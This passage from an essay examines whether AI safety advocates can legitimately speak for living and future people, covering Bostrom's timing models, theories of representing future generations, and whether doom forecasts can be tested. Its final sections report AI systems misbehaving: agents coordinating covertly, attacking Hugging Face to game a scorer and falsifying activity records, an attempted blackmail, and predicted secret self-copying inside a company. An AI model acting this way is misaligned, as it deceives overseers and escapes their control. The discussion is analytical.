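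All of these surveys sampled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Even within one country, answers can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a poll YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The date and setting may explain some of the gap, but neither result is a safe guide to opinion in Nigeria or Indonesia. Politico's question about keeping the American lead would also mean something quite different to a voter in Brazil.

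An advocate can cite Quinnipiac's polling to tell officials that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. This requires no authority from the respondents, because it only reports what they said. To act as their delegate, the advocate would need their authority and would have to follow their instructions, so an organisation that wants a complete halt would have to settle for a slowdown.

### Delay and the years people have left

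Future generations can't answer a survey, and a delay in AI development that benefits them may deprive living people of cures and years of life.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave great weight to future generations. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

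He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to a cure for ageing, their yearly risk of death could stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years of life. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and that a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*. Launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40, so launching gives more whenever *x* is below about 97%.

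This threshold depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of one third. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, so Bostrom then uses a model in which safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

Suppose the share is 10%. Each year of waiting gives the average living person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk from AI is falling fast enough to make up for it. Bostrom's formula puts the break-even point at a risk of about 19%. For people now alive, the best wait is about nine years if the risk today is 50%, and about eight months if it is 20%. If the risk is 10%, it is best for them to launch at once.

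If Ann and Ben cared only about their own expected years of life, they could use these assumptions to decide how long a pause to accept. Ann thinks a pause would halve a 10% risk, which for her would be worth waiting a little over two years. For Ben, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth waiting about two weeks.

Now suppose that the risk has fallen to 19% and governments extend the delay by another ten years. The risk falls to about 6.5%, which raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 81% to about 94%. But about 22% of the people alive at the start of the extension die before it ends, so the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch drops from 81% to 73%. If that person cares only about lifespan, they should oppose the extension. People born a century later would have good reason to favour it, if they can be said to have interests. They would even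 have reason to favour Ben's pause, because a short delay would do them almost no harm.

In Bostrom's models, the best date comes later if people give less weight to distant years or are reluctant to gamble the life they have, and often earlier if life after superintelligence would be much better. He thinks the most useful pause would come once such a system exists and researchers can test it, and would often last months or a few years. He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military projects. He draws no policy conclusion from the models alone. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the analysis that counts future people, and that a full answer would need to consider other factors too.

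Living people don't all have the same interest in delay either. On this model, the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Survey results only partly match this prediction. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions skewed older, and supporters skewed young and male. But Fortune reports that AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Bostrom expects such mismatches, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's future than about her own lifespan.

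A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted that people have these wishes, but replied that they also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. His reply deals with concern for family better than with the wish that the world not end. A living person may want humanity to continue long after everyone they love has died, and a poll can record that preference.

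In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58, and wrote about his own chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe killed him. Because his own life was at stake, he could object without invoking future generations.

### One organisation, two constituencies

An organisation can speak for both living and future people as long as the same policy serves both. On the assumptions above, if it puts the risk at 50%, it can ask for nine years of delay on behalf of everybody. After that, it has to choose which group to speak for. An organisation that puts the risk at 10% would have to choose from the start.

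Officials can find out whether an organisation would favour living people or future generations by asking when it would end the pause. The superintelligence statement would keep its ban until there is both scientific consensus and public buy-in, so living people could block a launch but not bring it forward. If 80% of them wanted to go ahead and scientists were still divided, the ban would stay. That may be a sensible way to protect future generations, but a seventy-year-old with a failing heart could fairly say that the signatories were not speaking for him.

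## Speaking for people who do not yet exist

People alive today can object to a long pause in AI development, but people born in 2150 can neither support nor oppose one. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone alive can represent future people. Most of this debate is about climate change and nuclear waste, but the same obstacles apply to AI. Future people cannot authorise anyone or hold anyone to account, nobody knows much about what they will want, and choices made today affect which people will be born.

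### Nobody has appointed a spokesperson

The simplest argument against speaking for future people runs like this:

1. Someone represents a group only if the group has authorised them.
2. People who do not exist cannot authorise anyone.
3. So nobody represents future people.

The second premise is secure, so a defender has to dispute the first. Parents, for example, can speak for a baby without needing the baby's vote. But Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out in *Enfranchising the future* that people act through their political representatives and not through their guardians. Americans can say that they made a law through Congress, but a baby whose guardian agrees to an operation has not agreed to it. An advocate who signs a statement for future generations is at best in the guardian's position.

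Beckman's *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025) argues that a representative claim can sometimes meet democratic standards even if nobody authorised it. Andrew Rehfeld, whose theory Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss, holds that an audience makes someone a representative by accepting them as one. The Philippine Supreme Court accepted children as representatives in this way when it let them sue on behalf of generations yet unborn.

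The political philosopher Anja Karnein thinks future generations can be represented, as Rutsche (2017) explains in *Institutions for Future Generations*, a review of the book that contains her chapter *Can We Represent Future Generations?* But she adds that an audience can accept a representative only if something connects that person with the group. Karnein favours a version of surrogate representation, in which representatives show by their personal characteristics, or by the positions they defend, that they are suited to speak for the group.

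This is the best reply to the argument, and it requires the audience to justify its choice of representative. An AI safety organisation cannot recognise itself as the representative of future generations, and a government that gives it that role has to explain what connects the organisation with people in 2150.

Santos Campos (2020) argues in *Representing the Future* that politicians should consider future people's interests, but that nobody can represent those people. A representative normally speaks for people who exist, but someone who speaks for the distant future has to invent the constituency and could attribute almost any opinion to it. Wallimann-Helmer, in *Representing Future Generations or Citizens' Interests in Sustainable Development?*, objects that the citizens who chose a representative for future people would not be the ones who had to accept the choice. One of his alternatives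 is to represent living citizens' own interest in sustainable development. An AI safety organisation could likewise speak for living members who want humanity to outlast them. Those members could object to what it said for them, but it could no longer claim to speak for future generations.

Beckman also doubts that democracy requires anyone to include future people. He thinks democratic legitimacy matters between those who govern and those they govern, and that one generation will hardly ever have real authority over the next, because the next can change the laws it inherits. A regime that used AI to enforce its rules permanently would be an unusual exception, since later generations could not repeal them. A proxy, meaning a living person or public office assigned to represent future people's presumed interests, might include them in some decisions. But Beckman (2023) argues in *Democratic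 Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* that a proxy could not give them the power to decide the rules of the political system.

### Nobody can dismiss one either

Representatives make mistakes, and some serve themselves, but future people can neither vote them out nor contradict them in public.

Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, emphasises that future people cannot contradict those who claim to speak for them, whereas some members of a marginalised group may manage to, even if they struggle to be heard. People can invoke future generations to support widely acceptable goals, such as a liveable environment, or bad ones such as, in one of her examples, rebuilding an empire. Karnein warns that speaking for people who cannot object is a convenient way to pursue one's own agenda.

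Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, has a good reply. Representatives of future people would have to be trustees, and not every trustee needs constant supervision. Parents who hire a nanny cannot watch her all day, so they choose her carefully, checking her references and trying to find out whether she likes children. Universities do much the same with professors. Mansbridge calls this a selection model of representation, as opposed to a sanction model, which relies on the threat of dismissal. Future people's inability to dismiss a representative matters less if those making the appointment choose someone who already cares about future people and has no conflicting interests.

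The reply works for a public office with a proper appointment process. It is weaker for AI safety advocates, because nobody outside their organisations appointed them to represent the future. A minister can check an advocate's record before inviting them, but the minister's judgment then has to replace both the election and the threat of dismissal.

Zwarthoed also discusses another writer's puzzle about who chooses the representatives of future people. Living people who do not care about the future will choose its representatives badly, while those who do care hardly need representatives to remind them. The puzzle is named after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zwarthoed answers that reminding people can change how much they care. A minister who had to answer questions every week about the effects AI policy will have in 2150 might start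 to think about those effects at other times too.

Setälä distinguishes misrepresenting future people's interests, by giving a mistaken or biased account of them, from neglecting those interests, by failing to give them proper consideration. An official who discards every submission that mentions future generations avoids being misled about them but is likely to neglect them, so ignoring future people is not a neutral choice either. Setälä thinks debate among many kinds of people can correct misrepresentation, though it may do less about negligence. On that view, an AI safety organisation should be one of several voices on the future, and the others should be free to contradict it.

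### What future people will want

Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn set out an argument from ignorance in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?* Representing people's interests requires knowing what those interests are. But people's wishes depend partly on the society they live in, and nobody knows what society will be like in 2150. People who have spent their lives in cities may not care about the wilderness their ancestors preserved for them. Even a perfect forecast of future people's wishes would not settle how to represent them, because they will disagree about priorities, as people do now.

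The usual reply to the objection that we cannot know what future people will want is that they will still need clean air, water and food. Beyleveld and colleagues extend this to whatever anyone needs to pursue any goal, including life, health, freedom of action and accurate information. A representative can defend these without guessing what future people's goals will be. Beyleveld and colleagues add that anyone who believes in human rights has to accept that future humans will hold them too, since people have these rights simply because they are human.

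This is enough to show that a lasting tyranny would be bad for people in 2150, but not which AI policy would be good for them. Ann and Ben, who disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk, could agree on everything future people will need and still disagree about the pause.

Karnein would deal with the uncertainty by limiting what representatives may do. *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner, 2022) quotes her worry that an open-ended mandate would give too much power to present people's interpretations of future interests. In her view, later generations can mostly govern themselves when their time comes. She makes an exception for policies that would leave them permanently using most of their creative energies to avoid a disaster their ancestors caused.

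Gardiner thinks Karnein sets the bar too high. He imagines a generation who inherit a thriving society and let it decline almost to her limit because they can't be bothered to maintain it. He also doubts that dangers are as easy to recognise as she supposes. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely through luck, and extensive research on existential risks is recent. That is a reason to pay people to look for such dangers.

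AI safety advocates don't need to settle this dispute in the case of a lasting loss of human control, which would be about as bad as anything Karnein has in mind. Her limit fits extinction less well, because nobody would be left to live with the consequences.

### Who future people will be

The hardest obstacle is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country can either use up its natural resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people live better for a century and worse afterwards. The decision also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries nobody living in the community would have been born if the country had chosen the other policy.

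Now take Ines, who is born three hundred years after the country decided to use up its resources. Her life is hard, but she is glad to have it. If the country had conserved its resources, Ines would not have had a better life. She would never have existed, and other people would have enjoyed the cleaner air. The argument then goes:

1. A choice harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
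2. Without the choice to use up the resources, Ines would not have existed.
3. A life worth living does not make Ines worse off than never existing.
4. So the choice did not harm Ines.

The same reasoning applies to everyone else in her generation whose life is worth living. Tännsjö shows in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that whatever the country decides, the representatives of the people born as a result will approve. If the country uses up its resources, Ines's representative has to report that she is content with the decision, because she owes her life to it. If the country conserves them, different people will be born, and their representative will report that they are content too.

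AI policy also affects who is born. A long pause in AI development would change when millions of couples meet and have children, so the people born in 2150 after a pause would mostly be different from those born without one. Both groups could be glad of the policy that produced them, so people born in 2150 may not have good reason to favour a pause.

*Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, reports that most philosophers think this conclusion can be avoided. One suggestion is to give rights to future people as a type, meaning whoever turns out to be alive, instead of to particular individuals. Another drops the comparison in the first premise, so that people can have a complaint if others leave them below a decent minimum, even though they could never have had anything better. Ines could then be glad to exist and still object to the poisoned rivers. Dennis Thompson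 proposes that trustees look after the democratic system itself, which they could do without knowing who will live under it.

Tännsjö is not persuaded. He thinks the choice may well be wrong, but that the interests of people who exist only because of it cannot make it wrong. He would give up on representing future people and ask the present generation to work out what is morally right.

The decent-minimum reply is the more useful one for AI safety advocates. It lets them say that whoever is alive in 2150 has a claim not to live under permanent tyranny. But it doesn't let them demand the best possible future on those people's behalf, because people comfortably above the minimum have no complaint.

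### A bad world and an empty one

Advocates often mention extinction together with a bad world in which people have permanently lost control, but the two affect a claim to represent the unborn very differently.

Tännsjö sorts future people by whether their existence depends on a decision. Necessary people, such as a baby due next week, will exist whatever is decided. Merely possible people would have existed only if the decision had gone the other way. After a couple of generations hardly anyone is a necessary person, because large decisions change who is born. But if humanity survives, somebody will be alive in 2150, and a bad world would leave that person below the decent minimum. Advocates can therefore still claim to speak for whoever is alive then when they warn against such a world.

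If humanity dies out in 2060, the people who might have lived in 2150 will never exist. The replies that helped in Ines's case don't apply to them, because those replies depend on the person eventually being born. People will have rights once they are born, but if no more people are born, there will be no such rights to violate.

On one view, nobody is wronged by never living. Tännsjö imagines three futures: one with no people, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody in any of them would protest on their own behalf, but people in a fourth future full of misery would. If an AI disaster left wretched survivors, their descendants would therefore have a complaint, but if it killed everybody, the people who were never born would not.

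This view doesn't make extinction acceptable, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. In 2060, that would include many people born in the 2030s and 2040s. An advocate who says we should not leave them to die is speaking about people who don't exist today but will exist when the disaster comes. The view only excludes from the constituency the billions who might have been born afterwards.

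Others think the loss of those billions would be the worst part of extinction. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, count every good life that never happens as a loss to the world, though not to the person who would have lived it. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, holds that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. This view gives a powerful reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't give advocates anyone to represent.

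Longtermists think that improving the far future may be a key priority of our time. According to Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy*, they often argue from beneficence, the duty to do good, whereas political philosophers pay more attention to justice and legitimacy. A claim to represent future people is a claim about legitimacy, so arguments from beneficence cannot settle it.

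Advocates could save the whole claim by holding that creating a happy person benefits that person. People who are never born would then have something at stake, and someone could try to represent them. In Tännsjö's example, one policy leads to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each possible person had one vote, the eleven billion would win. Giving more votes to people with more at stake reverses this result, but a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would still outvote the ten billion happy ones. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but most people who worry about extinction probably would not. Anyone who faithfully represented merely possible people would also have to campaign for larger families, since a couple's decision not to have a child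 could deny someone a happy life.

### Whom would future people accept?

Even if some claim to represent future people is defensible, we still need to ask who should make it. Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, start from Saward's idea that the people represented can accept or reject a representative claim. Future people can do neither, so Byskov and Hyams propose a hypothetical acceptance criterion. Under it, a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect those people would approve of if they could.

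They defend the criterion by comparison with medicine. When a patient is unconscious, a close relative may have to consent to treatment, and must go by what the patient would have agreed to. The comparison supports the idea that there are limits on what a proxy may choose. But a daughter deciding for her father has known him for decades, and he may wake up and tell her she was wrong, while a proxy for people in 2150 has never met them and can't be corrected by them.

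The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted hypothetical consent more generally. He argued that if an arrangement is fair, its fairness is the reason to accept it, and "you would have agreed to it" adds nothing of substance. By the same argument, what matters about representatives is whether they consider future people's interests fairly, and there is no need to imagine those people's approval.

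Byskov and Hyams don't decide whether Dworkin is right. If he is, they say, their criterion amounts to a demand for fair consideration, which people already expect of anyone in a position of trust. They also conclude that even if some future people would approve of a charming liar, there would still be good reason to prefer a representative who would serve them well. This concedes a good deal to Dworkin, because approval matters little if good service overrides it whenever the two conflict.

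Almost anyone can claim that future generations would approve of them, so Byskov and Hyams add two conditions that are easier to check. The epistemic condition, which concerns knowledge, requires representatives on climate policy to have a reasonable amount of experience of living with the harms of climate change, or with the hazards it is expected to make worse. Advisers can give them the science but can't easily teach them what it is like to lose a home to a flood.

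The motivational condition requires representatives to be sufficiently motivated to represent future people fairly. Because anyone can profess concern, Byskov and Hyams look for evidence of motivation that is harder to fake. They rely on the psychologist Daniel Batson's work, which suggests that people who feel empathy for a group are more likely to help it, and on studies finding that similar experiences often produce empathy. Both conditions lead them to favor communities that climate change has already harmed as representatives.

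One objection is that flood victims may want compensation now and leave later generations to pay for it. Byskov and Hyams think the two groups' interests will often coincide, because reducing poverty, for example, makes people less vulnerable both now and later. Another objection is that such representatives would neglect people alive today. Byskov and Hyams reply that present people would have their own representatives, and that the two sides would have to compromise.

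### The same test for AI

Byskov and Hyams confine their argument to climate change. The application to AI that follows is not theirs, and they might reject it.

For a bad world, their epistemic condition favours people whom AI has already harmed. A woman who loses her benefits because of an automated decision, and can find no one able to explain or reverse it, has experienced on a small scale what advocates warn about when they say people could lose control over their own lives. A researcher who has studied loss of control only in a laboratory knows more about the machine but less about what it is like to be subject to its decisions. On this test, the woman is the better representative, and the researcher should be her adviser.

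The condition of shared experience is a poor fit for extinction, because nobody has lived through it, though survivors of a genocide or an epidemic may come closer than most people to understanding it. Any future people who could approve of a representative would be living in a world where extinction had not happened, so they would have no experience of it to share. They would want someone acting for them now to have good judgment about the danger rather than shared experience. AI safety researchers may have that judgment, but so may some of their critics, and shared experience can't help anyone choose between them.

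Approval is hard to interpret in this case too. Suppose companies race to build superintelligence, run a one-in-three risk of killing everyone, and humanity survives. People in 2150 would owe their existence to the race and might be very glad it happened. They could still condemn the gamble, just as a man whose parents met as refugees can condemn the war that drove them from home. A useful criterion would have to be whether future people would approve of how a representative judged the risk at the time. The argument would then be about the quality of the judgment, as Dworkin thought it should be.

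Advocates can meet the motivational condition more easily. Byskov and Hyams accept that people without the relevant experience can have the right motives, and worry only that such motives are hard to verify. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to criticise it provides some evidence of those motives, and better evidence than a mission statement does.

The worry about short-term interests is more serious for AI than for climate. The woman who lost her benefits would probably want a right to appeal to a human, which might also help people later. The translator who has lost half her work to AI may want compensation, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. A panel about the future of AI could reasonably include both of them, along with somebody who understands how the most powerful systems fail. Byskov and Hyams suggest something similar, that a body covering many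 issues could include people with experience of each.

### Young people as proxies

Young people have an obvious link with the future because they will live in more of it. Setälä finds young climate activists' claims to speak for future generations fairly legitimate, although she has doubts about such claims in general. Knappe argues that young activists have reshaped the idea of justice between generations even though they are often marginal at UN climate meetings. Juliana Bidadanure, writing in the same book as Karnein, would reserve seats in parliament for the young, partly because they have a greater stake in the future.

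Young people's greater stake in the future doesn't guarantee that they share future generations' preferences. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that young people may prefer climate measures that help within their own lifetimes to measures whose benefits would come much later. Santos Campos cites evidence that young adults take more risks than older ones and tend to think in terms of urgency. He also asks whether a young proxy would be casting her own vote or someone else's.

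The surveys described earlier suggest that young people are also divided about AI. And even a healthy 20-year-old can die while waiting for a cure that AI might bring, a risk that people born in 2150 do not face.

Santos Campos makes a more modest proposal based on the link between the young and the future. He wants elected representatives to take seriously the interests children will have over their whole lives, rather than asking children to vote for the unborn. A girl born this year has an interest in what the world will be like in 2090, when she may be in her sixties and will share it with people who don't exist yet. A government that protects her interests in 2090 will protect many of theirs, but it will do less for people in 2300.

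With AI, most of these difficulties don't arise for the girl, because she already exists and no present decision can change who she is. If AI killed everyone in 2050, she would die at about 24, and a tyranny that began then could last for the rest of her life. Advocates who expect a catastrophe within decades can therefore make much of their case on behalf of children, whom elected governments already have a duty to represent. By the 2040s she will also be old enough to object if people who claimed to speak for her got her views wrong.

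## Whether the claims can be tested

An advocate might tell a minister that AI will probably destroy humanity, that people in 2150 would want the government to prevent this, and that the advocate speaks for those people. Critics often call such claims unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be false. "The boiler will break down one day" is unfalsifiable because a boiler that still works could always fail later. Adding a deadline, as in "The boiler will break down before March", makes the claim falsifiable because the tenants can wait until March and see.

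The charge that the claims cannot be tested means something different for each part of what the minister heard. For the prediction, it means that no evidence could refute it. For the wishes of people in 2150, it means that nobody can ask them, and for the claim to speak for them, that they cannot reject the advocate. This last objection would hold even if the advocate were right about everything else, including what people in 2150 will want, because on Saward's view the people represented must be able to reject the claim.

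### Predictions of catastrophe

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for making claims that cannot be tested. The three critics run Mechanize, an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI goals that its developers did not choose and cannot foresee, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. They predict that once such an AI is far more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

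Taken literally, the book's title would be refuted by a single superintelligence that left people alive. Nobody would want to run that test, and Barnett and colleagues instead ask what the theory predicts about existing AI systems. If it predicts nothing about them, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also object to the idea that an AI that seems friendly might only be pretending. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but they consider it silly to think so without specific evidence of a plot.

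Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human failings, so they count against the theory that AIs have alien drives. This answer weakens their main charge, because if human-like misbehaviour is evidence against the theory, then the theory predicts something about today's AI and observations can refute it. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

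*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply signed S.K., disputes that the misbehaviour is humanlike. S.K.'s main example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also argues that we can learn little from the absence of attempted takeovers, because no existing model could take over or survive without people.

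This argument has some merit. If a friendly AI and a scheming one would both behave well while they were weak, good behaviour can't distinguish them, but an attempt at sabotage could. Good behaviour should still count for something. An advocate who becomes more worried after each incident has to become at least slightly less worried after a period in which incidents could have happened and didn't. Otherwise their estimate of the risk could only rise, and the critics would be right that evidence makes no difference to it.

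Another common reply is that optimists' predictions are equally hard to test. Two people who both expect AI to become ever more powerful, and disagree only about the final outcome, will expect to see the same things until then. But optimists and pessimists usually disagree about the intervening years too. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control only in some circumstances and developers notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes tested on weak systems may fail on strong ones, when there will be no second try. How well fixes carry over from one generation of models to the next is therefore evidence about who is right, although it can't settle what a superintelligence would do.

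Some defenders add that a person can know how something will end without knowing the steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows this because beginners have lost to grandmasters thousands of times, and nobody has a similar record of encounters with superintelligence.

### Why probabilities are hard to check

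Many advocates give odds instead of predicting certain doom, and odds are harder to refute. In the earlier example, Ann puts the risk of extinction at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%. Suppose an official thinks one of them is right but has no idea which, and humanity then builds superintelligence and survives. Ann had given survival a 90% chance and Ben 99%, so the official's confidence in Ann should fall only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

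*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable records and no reliable theory, so they must rely on judgment.

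Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Officials also cannot simply trust whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of events fall below the second forecaster's floor. On each of those, the second forecaster loses at most about 0.01 points on average under a standard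 scoring rule, so the gap over all events is at most about 0.0001 points. Luck changes scores by far more than that, so telling the two apart would take something like 100 million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise advocates who count every possible future life as a loss from extinction. The total is so large that even a minute probability of extinction outweighs everything else. For anyone who reasons this way, no realistic evidence could lower the probability enough to change the policy, so it hardly matters whether the probability is testable.

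Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly political. They say a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify their risk estimates. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and this claim is doubtful too if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They recommended policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked that the policies also do good if the risk were high. Both requirements are sensible. It may also be right to put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but the reason is the value of liberty, not the difficulty of forecasting.

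Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants policymakers to use tools for handling uncertainty besides asking for a probability.

### What recent evidence has tested

The case for alarm depends on predictions that AI will become extremely capable within years, that some capable systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, that companies will fail to control them, and that the result could be extinction or a permanent loss of human control. There is now evidence relevant to all of these predictions except the last.

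Predictions of rapid progress have done well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

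In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of safety advocates, published *AI 2027*, an unusually detailed scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

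These results count against the view that advanced AI is a distant fantasy. They don't show that advanced AI is dangerous, because people who want faster AI development also expected rapid progress. The 2024 essay advised officials to prefer superforecasters to AI experts if they used anyone's estimates of extinction risk. The results weaken that advice, because the experts' forecasts of AI progress were closer. But by the essay's own reasoning, predicting test scores well doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

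The best evidence about unintended goals comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying what went wrong. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

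Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. Some also falsified parts of their own activity records, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

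The investigation supports the claim that capable AI systems can pursue a goal their developers did not intend, break rules they understand, and cooperate to do it. It doesn't show that the goal was alien, since students sometimes cheat too when they can't answer an exam question. It also doesn't settle whether Barnett and colleagues are right that an AI will turn out much as its developers train it. The agents disobeyed their instructions, but training may have taught them to value a high score above the instructions. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

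So was the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators also concentrated on agents that had used the message board, so their findings don't show how often AI agents in general behave like this. They relied on AI to read most of the records, which led to errors that they did not catch for some time.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, draws a more alarming conclusion than the joint report does. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, six months after her post, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. The date makes this prediction easier to test than most, but finding no secret copies wouldn't show that there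 are none. Researchers would have to test the ability directly, for example by letting agents attempt it in a sealed copy of a company's network.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also had to revise their views. Their thesis in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), which they describe as partly a prediction, is that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. After the incidents of 2026, they admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. But they think another of their predictions held up, because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while it was still far from causing serious harm and while the agents were bad at hiding it.

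That is a fair point in favour of people who expect developers to find problems in time, including Barnett and colleagues. However, OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, weeks before the attack. The company either missed this early warning, which made it of little use, or noticed and didn't stop the agents.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue". They treat the incident as evidence about a company, and want investigators to examine how OpenAI designed the tests and what its managers decided. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they say known control methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't expect those methods to be enough for more capable agents. Negligence by companies would also strengthen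 the safety advocates' case in one respect, because that case has never depended on companies being careful.

The two camps have further disagreements that evidence could settle within a few years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that external controls, such as monitoring and isolating AI systems, can keep people safe even if the systems have bad goals. For each disagreement, an official can ask both sides what they expect to see in the next two years and what result would change their minds.

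### What people in 2150 will want

No pollster can interview people in 2150, but some statements about them are much safer than others.

| Statement about people in 2150 | What anyone can check now | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| They will want not to be poisoned | People in every known society want this | Safe |
| They will want the power to change their own laws | People often resist losing it, though some have given it up willingly | Fairly safe |
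| They will want to exist | Most living people are glad to be alive, but people who never exist have no wishes to check | Unclear |
| They will wish that we had paused AI development | Researchers can study the risks, but nobody knows what a pause would achieve or cost | Speculative |
| They will want a particular AI treaty | The same, and the answer also depends on the treaty's details | Very speculative |

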